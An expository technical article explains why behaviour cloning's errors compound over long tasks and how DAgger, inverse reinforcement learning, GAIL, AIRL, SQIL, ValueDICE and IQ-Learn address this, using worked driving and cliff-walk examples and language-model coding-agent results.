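# Distribution matching and inverse reinforcement learning as remedies for compounding imitation error

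## Imitation learning and how small errors grow

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from records of an expert at work. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to write down what the expert is trying to achieve. For example, it is much easier to record an hour of good driving than to write a formula for it. Engineers have used imitation learning for cars, helicopters, robots and video games, and developers also use it when they train language models on example answers.

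The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a program to predict what the expert does next. Its known weakness is that the training records cover only the situations the expert encountered. A learner that makes a mistake ends up in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another, and the errors compound. Inverse reinforcement learning, adversarial imitation and moment matching all address this by letting the learner act, comparing the situations it reaches with the expert's, and training it until the two are similar. These methods have better worst-case guarantees than the classical one for behaviour cloning. Most developers still use cloning, and researchers disagree about how much they lose by doing so.

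### States, actions and the imitation gap

Suppose a car is learning to drive from a human. At each step the car is in some state (its position, its speed, the view through the windscreen) and takes an action, such as braking or turning the wheel. The action and the traffic produce the next state. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state, so the human driver also counts as a policy. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in the task. Ten minutes of driving at five decisions a second makes H = 3,000. A rollout is a drive that the learner makes itself, and training on rollouts is called on-policy.

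A reward scores each step, here with a number between 0 and 1. A policy's expected total reward is the sum of these rewards over a run, averaged over chance. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) defines the imitation gap as the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. The learner sees only the recordings, never the reward, so a useful guarantee has to hold whatever the true reward is.

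A policy's occupancy is how often it visits each state and takes each action there over a whole run. If the car spends 2% of its steps braking on the hard shoulder, its occupancy for that state and action is 2%. Expected total reward depends only on these frequencies, so two policies with the same occupancy have the same expected total reward under every possible reward function.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) define the state of an agent that works with tools over many turns as its whole interaction history, consisting of the task, the agent's earlier actions and whatever the environment returned. An agent's mistake therefore stays in its state unless someone edits it out, whereas a car that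 drifts can return to an ordinary state by steering back.

### Cloning and the quadratic bound

Cloning needs only the recordings. The engineer splits them into pairs of a state and the action the expert took there, then uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the action from the state. With a pretrained language model, this is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the expert's action.

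A low error rate on held-out examples is a good forecast of the error rate in use for a model that classifies photographs, but it may not be for one that drives a car, because the car's actions affect what it sees next. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car approaching a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly and the policy learns to rely on it. The held-out error is very low, but when the car brakes once by mistake on the road, its previous action becomes "brake" and it keeps braking. Several self-driving teams had reported this problem, and de Haan and colleagues had attributed it to the learner mistaking correlation for cause. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner in those set-ups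 observes all the relevant variables, and that covariate shift, a difference between the training states and the states in use, explains the failure well enough.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the imitation gap can grow quadratically with the task length H. If the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert on a fraction ε of steps, measured on the expert's states, the gap can reach the order of εH².

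If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, then until the learner makes its first mistake, it is in states the expert would also have reached. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore no more than its error rate at step t on the expert's states. These error rates add up to εH over all H steps, so the chance of making any mistake is at most εH. In the worst case, the learner earns nothing after its first mistake, which loses at most H in reward. The expected loss is therefore at most εH².

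No proof can give a better bound without further assumptions, because the loss does grow this way on some problems. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point to examples in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. One, due to Kääriäinen, is a sequence predictor that trains with the correct previous symbol as its input but then has to run on its own previous prediction. At an error rate of 1% and a length of 100, the formula they quote gives about 29 wrong symbols, compared with the 1 expected from the training error. A sequence in which every symbol should repeat the one before produces exactly that formula, because after one error the predictor repeats the wrong symbol until a second error flips it back.

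### The cliff and the open path

A walk along a cliff edge shows the mechanism more simply. Swamy and colleagues use a version that they describe as folklore. Suppose the walk lasts 100 steps and the learner falls with probability 0.01 at each step, losing that step and every step after. The chance that it has fallen by step t is 1 − 0.99^t, which is 1% at the first step, about 39% by step 50 and 63% by step 100. The expected number of lost steps is the sum of these chances over the 100 steps, which is about 37. If the learner lost only the step on which each error happened, the expected loss would be 1.

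The quadratic bound allows a loss of 100 here, the entire walk. The actual loss is lower because a fall comes halfway along on average and the learner can fall only once. Swamy and colleagues reach the bound by moving all of the learner's errors to the first step, so that it falls there with probability εH and makes no errors afterwards. Its average error rate is still ε. With the numbers above, that learner is certain to fall at the first step and loses all 100.

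Rarer errors make the quadratic growth easier to see. At one fall per thousand steps, a 100-step walk loses 4.9 steps on average, and a 200-step walk loses 18.8, nearly four times as many.

Without the cliff, the learner still errs on 1% of its steps, but it returns to the path on the next step. It loses 1 on average over a walk of 100 steps and 10 over a walk of 1,000. The expected loss is εH, so it grows only linearly with the length of the walk.

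The two walks differ in the price of a single wrong action, and the standard name for that price is recoverability, μ. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define it as the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of

Q(state, expert's action) − Q(state, other action),

where Q is the expected reward from taking the action and letting the expert handle everything afterwards. So μ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over. (A low μ means an easy recovery, which is slightly confusing given the name.) On the open path μ is 1. On the cliff it is about H, since even a perfect expert cannot climb back up. Real tasks mix the two. A coding agent that edits the wrong file can usually undo the edit, but once it has submitted a wrong patch there may be no second chance.

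The definition concerns the expert's ability to recover, not the learner's. Swamy and colleagues illustrate the difference with LOOP, an example borrowed from Ross's work. The expert could return from the bad state in one step, so μ is 1. But the expert never goes there, so the recordings contain nothing about that state, and a cloned learner that strays into it can keep making mistakes until the run ends. Even when the expert could recover easily, the learner still needs some source of information about how to do so.

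This analysis covers the worst case, and many practitioners have used behavioral cloning successfully. Spencer and colleagues point out that if the policy class can represent the expert exactly and data are plentiful, ε approaches zero, so the factor multiplying it hardly matters. The quadratic growth also comes from measuring error by counting mistakes, and Foster and colleagues show that training with log loss can avoid it.

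### Drift in language-model agents

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how cloned language models drift from their expert when working as coding agents, which fix software bugs over dozens of turns. The two student models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, had learned by cloning from recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team ran each model 50 times on ten bugs, converted the history at every turn into a vector with an embedding model, and measured the distance between the students' set of vectors and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Expert runs stayed close to one another throughout.

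The theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not show that loss is quadratic. An agent's history includes all of its own prose, so some of the distance may come from accumulated differences in style that don't add to the loss.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's own past errors, when they remain in its context, lead to further errors, an effect it calls self-conditioning. When the researchers kept only the most recent turns in the context of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the model executed a long task correctly for longer, and shorter windows worked better. This suggests that errors in the context cause some of the later ones, though deleting the history works only on tasks that don't require memory of distant turns. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect.

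### Asking the expert, or matching occupancy

When the learner reaches states the demonstrations do not cover, one remedy is to ask the expert what to do in those states, as Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) does. The other remedy needs nothing more from the expert after the demonstrations. It runs the learner, compares the learner's occupancy with the expert's, and trains the learner to close the difference. This penalizes straying even in states for which nobody has supplied a correct action. Inverse reinforcement learning, adversarial imitation and moment matching take this approach.

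DAgger first trains a policy by cloning the expert. It then runs the policy, and the expert labels every state the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there. DAgger adds these labelled states to the data set, retrains the policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. In the early rounds the expert can also choose some of the actions during the run, with a probability that shrinks towards zero, because a poor first policy would otherwise fill the data with states that a better one would never reach.

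If the final policy disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the steps in its own rollouts, the imitation gap is at most μεH. The bound follows from starting with the expert in control of every step and handing steps to the learner one at a time, from first to last. Each of the H handovers adds at most μ times the chance that the two disagree at that step. When μ is near 1, the gap grows at most linearly with the horizon. In the cliff example, μ is about H, so the bound is quadratic again. Swamy and colleagues prove that on some problems where mistakes are this hard to recover from, the learner must make errors ever more rarely as the task gets longer, even if it can consult the expert at any time.

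Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, with a human supplying the steering. Cloning did not improve with more expert laps, which were all much alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track. In a Mario game, the cloned player kept getting stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped from a distance and so never showed how to get over one from right beside it. Both experiments demonstrate the mechanism clearly, but with very weak learners. The kart's controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, so the results are weak evidence of how much a modern network would benefit.

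More recent evidence comes from language models. Li and colleagues used DAgger to train students of 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix software bugs, mixing student and teacher turns within each run and collecting the teacher's action at every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues, the smaller student solved 27.3%, against 22.9% with SFT, and the larger solved 29.8%, against 23.4%. On the 466 tasks they could run, that is roughly 20 extra bugs for the smaller student and 30 for the larger, so the evidence that DAgger helped is stronger than the evidence for how much it helped. They also measured how far the smaller student's choices diverged from the teacher's in states the student had reached. Under SFT the divergence fell to about 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued, while under DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

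Lauffer and colleagues used a looser scheme. The student begins the task, the expert takes over at a random turn and finishes, and the student trains only on the expert's part of the runs that pass the tests. Training on 961 such runs and 961 ordinary demonstrations brought their larger student to 39.0% on the same benchmark, compared with 36.0% for 3,000 ordinary demonstrations. They acknowledge that the scheme lacks DAgger's formal guarantee.

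Both language-model experiments used a model as the expert, so it could answer at any time. A human expert correcting a car, by contrast, has to supply the right steering quickly for a vehicle that is not responding to their input, which Spencer and colleagues consider impractical in many settings. Occupancy matching does not require these corrections, but the learner has to make its mistakes in an accurate simulator or on the real road.

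## How inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation work

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to increase its expected total reward. This requires a reward, which demonstrations don't include. Inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL) infers a reward from the demonstrations and usually then trains the learner on it. Adversarial methods grew out of this idea. The first ones removed the need for hand-picked features, and some later ones also work without a simulator, although this has larger drawbacks than it seems.

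### Many rewards explain one expert

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, started from a policy and described the whole set of reward functions for which that policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the total reward the expert can expect from state s onwards. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every state and every alternative action,

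average V of the next state after the expert's action ≥ average V of the next state after the alternative.

The reward for the present state drops out of the comparison because the expert collects it whichever action comes next.

Too many rewards pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere makes V zero everywhere, so every inequality holds with equality and every policy is optimal. Doubling a reward that passes gives another that passes. The recordings may not be enough to choose even among sensible candidates. For example, a driver who slows before each junction could be avoiding collisions or saving fuel. An inverse RL algorithm therefore needs another rule for choosing among them, such as preferring the reward under which the expert outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

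### Matching feature averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the ambiguity by not trying to recover the true reward. They assume that this reward is a weighted sum, w·φ(s), of k state features that an engineer can list. Each feature is between 0 and 1 and might record, in a driving task, whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The weights w are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1.

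Like most of the papers below, theirs treats a run as endless and multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then does the work of the horizon H, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. A policy's feature averages, or moments, are the expected discounted sums of its features, μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)]. The proof that matching them is enough takes two lines:

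expected total reward of π = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖

The first line moves the weights outside the sum. The second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that w has length at most 1. If the learner's feature averages are within ε of the expert's, its total reward is also within ε of the expert's, whatever the weights are. If the true reward is only approximately a weighted sum of the features, the bound on the reward gap increases by an amount proportional to the approximation error.

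The training loop looks for such a policy as follows.

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature averages.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy by RL on the reward those weights define, measure its feature averages and go back to step 2.

The loop produces a list of policies, and some weighted mixture of them has feature averages within ε of the expert's. To follow the mixture, the learner draws one policy at the start of each run and uses it throughout. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version in which the reward weights are the difference between the expert's feature averages and those of the closest mixture so far.

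Step 2 is the same computation that trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate the expert's averages from the learner's. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the whole algorithm as one program learning to distinguish the expert from every policy tried so far, while another searches for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert. The algorithm therefore has the basic structure of adversarial imitation, with a very simple classifier.

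The method has two practical drawbacks. Each round requires solving a complete RL problem, which takes a simulator or a known model of how the world responds. Someone also has to choose the features, and if they leave out something the expert cares about, such as distance from cyclists, a learner can match the expert's average on every chosen feature and still drive dangerously.

### A game over the weights

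Feature matching also copies the expert's faults. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee runs in both directions, so the learner does almost as well as the expert and also almost as badly. They recast the problem as a zero-sum game. One player chooses the learner's policy, the other chooses the weights, and the payoff is the learner's total reward minus the expert's:

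max over policies, min over weights: w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert).

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the engineer has to know that more of each feature is never worse.

The value of this game is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of play doesn't affect the value, so we can assume the weights are chosen first. The policy player can then choose the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, the value is positive. Suppose the features are "no collision" and "not on the hard shoulder", and the expert is on the hard shoulder in 2% of steps. Feature matching reproduces the 2%, whereas the solution of the game stays off the shoulder altogether, provided this causes no collisions.

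Syed and Schapire solve the game by keeping one weight per feature. In each round they train a policy on the current weights and then shrink every weight, with the largest reductions where the policy compares best with the expert. This shifts the relative weight toward features where the policy falls short, so the next policy has to improve there. With k features, the number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's method. Syed and Schapire's method also works without an expert if the expert's averages are set to zero, in which case it returns the policy with the best worst-case performance over all permitted weights.

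### Choosing among matching policies

Several policies can have the same feature averages. If the only feature is the length of the journey, a driver who always takes one ten-mile route matches a driver who alternates between two ten-mile routes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) picks the behaviour with the greatest entropy, meaning the most random behaviour that still matches the averages in the data, because anything less random would assume a preference that the data do not support.

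When each action has only one possible outcome, this rule gives each possible run a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A route worth one point more than another is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely, so with only two routes the driver takes the better one 73% of the time. The rule therefore allows for an expert who sometimes takes the worse route, whereas under Ng and Russell's condition a single such choice counts against every reward that ranks the other route higher. This matters because recordings of real drivers are noisy. To fit the weights, the program raises the probability of the recorded runs by gradient ascent. The gradient is the expert's feature averages minus the model's, so fitting stops when the two match.

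The same rule has a step-by-step form that also covers actions with uncertain outcomes:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a′)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × (average V of the next state)

Researchers call Q and V "soft" because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum. If a state has two actions, both with Q = 1, then V = 1 + log 2 ≈ 1.69, where the extra 0.69 is a bonus for randomness.

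### From inverse RL to matching occupancy

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), removed the hand-picked features. They let the reward be any function of state and action, and worked out which policy emerges if one runs maximum-entropy inverse RL and then trains a policy on the result. The inverse RL stage chooses a reward r to maximise

(expert's expected reward) − max over π of [π's expected reward + entropy of π] − ψ(r).

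The last term, ψ, is a convex penalty that restrains the reward, since a function this flexible could otherwise fit every accident of a small data set. The RL stage then finds the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy under r. (Ho and Ermon write the problem with costs, so their signs are reversed.)

Expected reward is a sum over states and actions of occupancy times reward. Writing ρ for the learner's occupancy and ρ_E for the expert's, the inverse RL stage is therefore a game with the payoff

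Σ (ρ_E − ρ) r − ψ(r) − entropy of π,

which the reward player maximises and the policy player minimises. Each occupancy belongs to exactly one policy, so the policy player can just as well choose ρ directly. The possible occupancies form a convex set, and the payoff is convex in ρ and concave in r. A game like this has a saddle point, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone, and the order of play makes no difference. Inverse RL finds the reward at the saddle point, and RL on that reward finds the policy there.

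Now let the policy player go first. For a given policy, the best the reward player can do is

d(ρ, ρ_E) = max over r of [Σ (ρ_E − ρ) r − ψ(r)],

which measures how far apart the two occupancies are. The policy player minimises d(ρ, ρ_E) minus the entropy. So inverse RL followed by RL produces the same policy as matching occupancy directly, and nobody has to finish estimating the reward first.

The duality is easiest to see without the penalty. If the learner visits some state and action too rarely, the reward there can rise without limit and make d infinite, so d is finite only when the occupancies agree everywhere. The rewards act as Lagrange multipliers, one for each state and action, that enforce the constraint ρ = ρ_E. Older inverse RL algorithms adjust the rewards slightly and then solve the entire RL problem again.

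Exact agreement is a poor goal in practice because a finite set of recordings misses most states, and the learner would have to avoid every missing state. The choice of ψ determines how strictly to penalize differences between the learner and the recordings. If ψ permits only rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features, the result is Abbeel and Ng's objective with an added entropy term. Ho and Ermon chose a ψ that permits any reward and turns measuring the distance between learner and expert into a classification problem.

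### The discriminator and the training loop

In GAIL, a discriminator D looks at a state and action and estimates the probability that they came from the expert. With Ho and Ermon's choice of ψ, the distance becomes

max over D of: E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s,a))].

This is the negative of the log loss for telling the two apart. (Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that the pair came from the learner, so their paper swaps D and 1 − D.) Up to a constant, the maximum equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The best discriminator is D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ). If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the learner, D is 0.75, and if the occupancies match, D is 0.5 everywhere. Generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training a generator against a classifier, use the same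 objective.

The policy's reward for each step is −log(1 − D(s,a)), which rises as the step looks more like the expert's. A common alternative is log D − log(1 − D). Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, show that with the optimal discriminator this equals log(ρ_E/ρ), so it is positive for steps the learner takes less often than the expert and negative for steps it takes more often. Because −log(1 − D) is never negative, it also rewards the learner for prolonging a task that can end early, whether or not the expert would have.

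One iteration of GAIL has three stages:

1. Run the current policy and record its rollouts.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, using the new rollouts and the expert's recordings.
3. For each step of the rollouts, add up the discriminator's rewards from there to the end of the run. Then take one gradient step on the policy, making actions with higher totals more likely.

For the policy step, Ho and Ermon used TRPO, an RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, because reward totals from a few rollouts are noisy. The method also allows an entropy bonus, which they used on only one task. It alternates updates to the two networks without training either to completion, which avoids the full RL problem that earlier methods had to solve in every round.

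The summing in stage 3 addresses compounding error. Unlike cloning, GAIL scores an action by all the states that follow, so an action that leads back to states like those in the demonstrations scores well even if no expert demonstrated that action.

### One iteration by hand

Suppose the discriminator receives two features of each step. The first, x₁, is 1 if the car is in its lane and 0 if it is on the hard shoulder. The second, x₂, is 1 if the wheel is straight and 0 if the driver is turning it. The expert is in lane on every step and has the wheel straight on 90% of them. The learner is in lane on 60% of steps and has the wheel straight 80% of the time, both in lane and on the shoulder.

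The discriminator is D = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at zero, so D is 0.5 for every pair. The gradient of the objective is

E_expert[(1 − D)x] − E_learner[D x] = 0.5 × (expert's averages − learner's averages) = 0.5 × (0.4, 0.1) = (0.2, 0.05).

With a step size of 5, the weights become (1, 0.25), and the learner's rewards are now as follows.

| Step | z | D | Reward, −log(1 − D) |
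|---|---|---|---|
| In lane, wheel straight | 1.25 | 0.78 | 1.502 |
| In lane, turning | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.313 |
| On shoulder, wheel straight | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.826 |
| On shoulder, turning | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

Now take a learner that is on the shoulder with two steps left. Turning the wheel puts it back in lane for the last step, and holding the wheel straight leaves it where it is. On the last step it can expect 0.8 × 1.502 + 0.2 × 1.313 = 1.464 in lane, but only 0.8 × 0.826 + 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.799 on the shoulder. The totals are

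wheel straight: 0.826 + 0.799 = 1.625

turning: 0.693 + 1.464 = 2.157.

Turning earns less immediate reward, since the expert usually keeps the wheel straight, but it earns 0.532 more over the two steps. Let the learner's probability of turning on the shoulder be p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At p = 0.2, θ is −1.386. The gradient of the expected total reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p) × 0.532 = 0.085, so a step size of 10 raises θ to −0.535 and p to 0.37. After one iteration, the learner steers back onto the road nearly twice as often, even though the expert was never on the shoulder and so never demonstrated how to recover.

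The discriminator's first step went in the direction of the difference in feature averages, and so does the first reward in Abbeel and Ng's simpler algorithm. Once the averages match, the best weights for a linear discriminator are zero, so it gives the learner no further signal. A neural network can also respond to combinations of features, such as turning the wheel while on the shoulder, which is why GAIL can match occupancy and not just a fixed list of averages.

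### What AIRL changes

A successful run of GAIL yields no usable reward, because the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every input once the learner's and expert's occupancies match. Because GAIL recovers no reward function, the 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* does not class it as fully inverse RL.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (AIRL), wanted a reward that would still work after the environment changed, for example in a car with weaker brakes. AIRL keeps GAIL's loop and its need for rollouts, but builds the discriminator out of the policy and a separate function f:

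D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)), with f = g + γh(s′) − h(s).

Rearranging the formula for D gives log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s), so the policy trains on f plus a bonus for randomness. When training converges, f does not become constant, as GAIL's discriminator does.

The two h terms address a form of Ng and Russell's ambiguity. In the discounted sum of rewards over a run, γh(s′) at one step cancels −h(s) at the next, leaving only −h of the starting state, which no action can change. Rewards that differ only by such terms therefore favour the same policies. They are no longer interchangeable after the dynamics change if the learned reward includes information about where actions used to lead, because that information is then out of date. AIRL uses h to capture this part and transfers only g. According to *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), if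 both the true reward and g depend only on the state, training identifies the true reward up to a constant.

Someone who only wants a policy for the same environment needs none of this. For them, AIRL differs from GAIL mainly in that its discriminator's formula includes the policy's action probabilities.

### Fixed rewards: SQIL

GAIL's training loop is awkward to run because the discriminator and policy must each adapt as the other changes, and each discriminator update needs fresh rollouts. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, imitating an expert with GAIL took about as many environment steps as training that expert with TRPO on the true reward.

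*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) drops the discriminator. It assigns a reward of 1 to every recorded expert step and 0 to every step the learner takes. The training program stores both kinds of step in a replay buffer and draws samples containing equal numbers of each. It then fits a soft Q-function by minimising the squared difference between Q(s,a) and r + γV(s′). The learner follows the maximum-entropy rule, choosing actions with probabilities proportional to exp Q.

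SQIL works even though the learner earns 0 for a perfect copy of the expert's action, because the Q-function passes value backwards from each state to the actions that lead to it. States in the recordings acquire high values from their rewards of 1. An action on the hard shoulder earns nothing itself, but if it leads to one of those states, its Q-value includes γ times that state's value, which makes it higher than the Q-value of an action that stays on the shoulder. The method needs rollouts for this because only the learner's own steps provide data on which actions lead back to those states.

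SQIL's rewards are cruder than a discriminator's. As the learner improves, the buffer fills with expert-like steps labelled 0 alongside the recorded ones labelled 1, and the effective reward for behaving like the expert falls towards a half. Reddy and colleagues found this harmless if they stopped training when the loss reached its minimum. They justify SQIL by relating it to cloning: apart from one term for the value of the starting state, its gradient matches that of cloning's log loss plus a penalty on the size of the rewards that Q implies. This explains why the learner can return to the expert's states, but it doesn't show that SQIL minimises a distance between occupancies, so SQIL doesn't automatically inherit the guarantees of methods that do.

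### A change of variables: ValueDICE

Kostrikov and colleagues' algorithm, ValueDICE, aims to match occupancy from recordings alone. It begins with another distance, the KL divergence, which is the average of log(ρ/ρ_E) over the learner's occupancy. A standard identity turns it into an optimisation over a function x:

−KL(ρ, ρ_E) = min over x of: log E_expert[exp x(s,a)] − E_learner[x(s,a)].

The second average is the obstacle, because it requires rollouts. One earlier attempt to save on them took this kind of average over old rollouts in a replay buffer, which matches the expert to a blend of past policies and not to the present one. Kostrikov and colleagues instead replace x with a difference,

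x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ × (average of ν(s′,a′)),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the learner would choose there. Adding this up along a discounted run gives ν₀ − γν₁ + γν₁ − γ²ν₂ + …, and everything cancels except ν₀. The average over the learner's whole run collapses to an average over its first step, leaving

max over π, min over ν: log E_expert[exp(ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′))] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)].

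The program can estimate both terms from the expert's recordings and a list of starting states. It needs no rollouts and no separate RL algorithm, though π and ν are still trained with opposing objectives.

Matching occupancies this way requires the logarithm of ρ/ρ_E to stay bounded, a condition that Kostrikov and colleagues state in a footnote. If the learner can reach a state that the expert never visits, the ratio there is infinite. On the cliff walk, a careful expert is never at the bottom, so the condition fails for any learner with some chance of falling. The recordings cannot fix this, because the formula also needs ν at actions the learner might choose, and the recordings show only the consequences of the expert's actions.

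Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, raise further objections. The formula takes logarithms and exponentials of averages, so estimates of its gradient from small batches are biased. Kostrikov and colleagues knew about this bias and found that it made little difference on their benchmarks. ValueDICE also mixes in replay-buffer samples when demonstrations are scarce, which changes the objective it was meant to preserve. Sun and colleagues also argue that the change of variables depends on an assumption that rarely holds in training. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) states this assumption as a requirement that the learner's samples come from a stationary distribution. It also reports that ValueDICE sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy, depending on which RL algorithm had produced the demonstrations.

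### One function for reward and policy: IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, remove the game instead. They start from Ho and Ermon's max-min problem and use the fact that a soft Q-function already contains both players' choices. The policy is proportional to exp Q, and the reward follows by turning the equation for Q around:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × (average V of the next state), with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a′).

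For any Q, the best policy against the implied reward is therefore available by formula, and the inner minimisation disappears. What remains is a maximisation over Q alone:

max over Q: E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γV(s′))] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)].

The first term raises the implied reward on the expert's steps. The function φ is concave and serves the same purpose as the penalty ψ. Garg and colleagues mostly use φ(r) = r − r²/(4α), which penalizes large rewards and corresponds to a distance called the χ² divergence. The second term subtracts the highest return any policy could expect under the same reward, including the entropy bonus. So Q scores higher when the expert does well compared with the best alternative, which is the aim of inverse RL.

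The objective is concave in Q, so it has a single maximum when Q is stored as a table. This is not guaranteed when Q is a neural network. With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the sum inside V also becomes hard to compute, so a second network has to approximate the policy. Training then alternates between the two networks again, but the policy network is trained only to match exp Q rather than oppose it.

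IQ-Learn comes in a version with rollouts and a version without, and the difference lies in how they estimate the second term. By the same cancellation that ValueDICE uses, (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] equals the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over any policy's occupancy. The online version takes this average over a half-and-half mixture of the learner's rollouts and the expert's recordings, so training adjusts V in the states the learner actually reaches. The offline version uses the expert's recordings alone. With the χ² choice of φ, its loss simplifies to

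−E_expert[Q(s,a) − V(s)] + (1/4α) E_expert[(Q(s,a) − γV(s′))²].

Under the maximum-entropy rule, Q(s,a) − V(s) equals log π(a|s), so the first half of the loss is the log loss of ordinary cloning. The second half penalises large implied rewards and ties the value of each recorded step to that of the next, which can help when demonstrations are few. Researchers have since applied the idea to text. However, the loss averages only over states the expert visited, so it doesn't change when the learner drifts onto the hard shoulder. Guarantees that depend on measuring the learner's own occupancy therefore don't apply to the offline version.

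## Why matching visited states makes the error bound linear

The quadratic bound for cloning uses only the error rate on the expert's states, so it has to cover anything that might follow a mistake. A learner that trains on its own rollouts makes its mistakes during training, so the discriminator can score what follows them. Swamy and colleagues built a general theory on this difference. Their bounds depend on which quantities a method compares with the expert's and how closely it matches them, not on the training algorithm, so one bound covers a whole family of methods.

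As in GAIL, the learner plays against a discriminator, but here the discriminator picks the function f of state and action whose average under the learner differs most from its average under the expert. The function can represent either a reward or a value, which is the reward still to come.

### Three ways to write the imitation gap

Reward moments are averages of functions that might be the true reward r. They use the imitation gap exactly as defined:

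gap = E_expert[Σ r(s_t,a_t)] − E_learner[Σ r(s_t,a_t)].

The recordings supply the first average, and the second needs rollouts.

Value moments come from a result called the performance difference lemma, which Swamy (2026), in *Efficient Interactive Learning*, credits to Kakade and Langford. Let Q^π(s,a) be the expected reward from taking action a in state s and letting policy π handle everything afterwards, let V^π(s) be the average of Q^π over π's own choices, and let J(π) be π's expected total reward. For any two policies,

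J(π′) − J(π) = E_π′[Σ (Q^π(s_t,a_t) − V^π(s_t))].

To prove it, follow a rollout of π′. At each step, Q^π(s_t,a_t) is the average of r_t + V^π(s_{t+1}), so the sum on the right has the same average as

Σ (r_t + V^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t)).

Each V^π(s_{t+1}) cancels with the next term of the sum, and the value after the last step is zero. The sum therefore equals the rollout's total reward minus V^π(s₁), which averages to J(π′) − J(π).

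Putting the expert in the place of π′ and the learner in the place of π gives the off-policy value moments:

gap = E_expert[Σ (Q^learner(s_t,a_t) − average of Q^learner(s_t,a) over the learner's choices)].

Every state in this formula comes from the recordings, so a program can work with it offline. But Q^learner is unknown, because it depends on the environment and on everything the learner would do later. The discriminator class must therefore include every function that could be the Q-function of some policy under some reward, and this set can be much more complicated than the set of rewards.

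Swapping the two policies and changing the sign gives the on-policy value moments:

gap = E_learner[Σ (average of Q^expert(s_t,a) over the expert's choices − Q^expert(s_t,a_t))].

The training states are now ones the learner itself visits. This requires rollouts and an expert who can give the right action in any state the learner reaches, as in DAgger.

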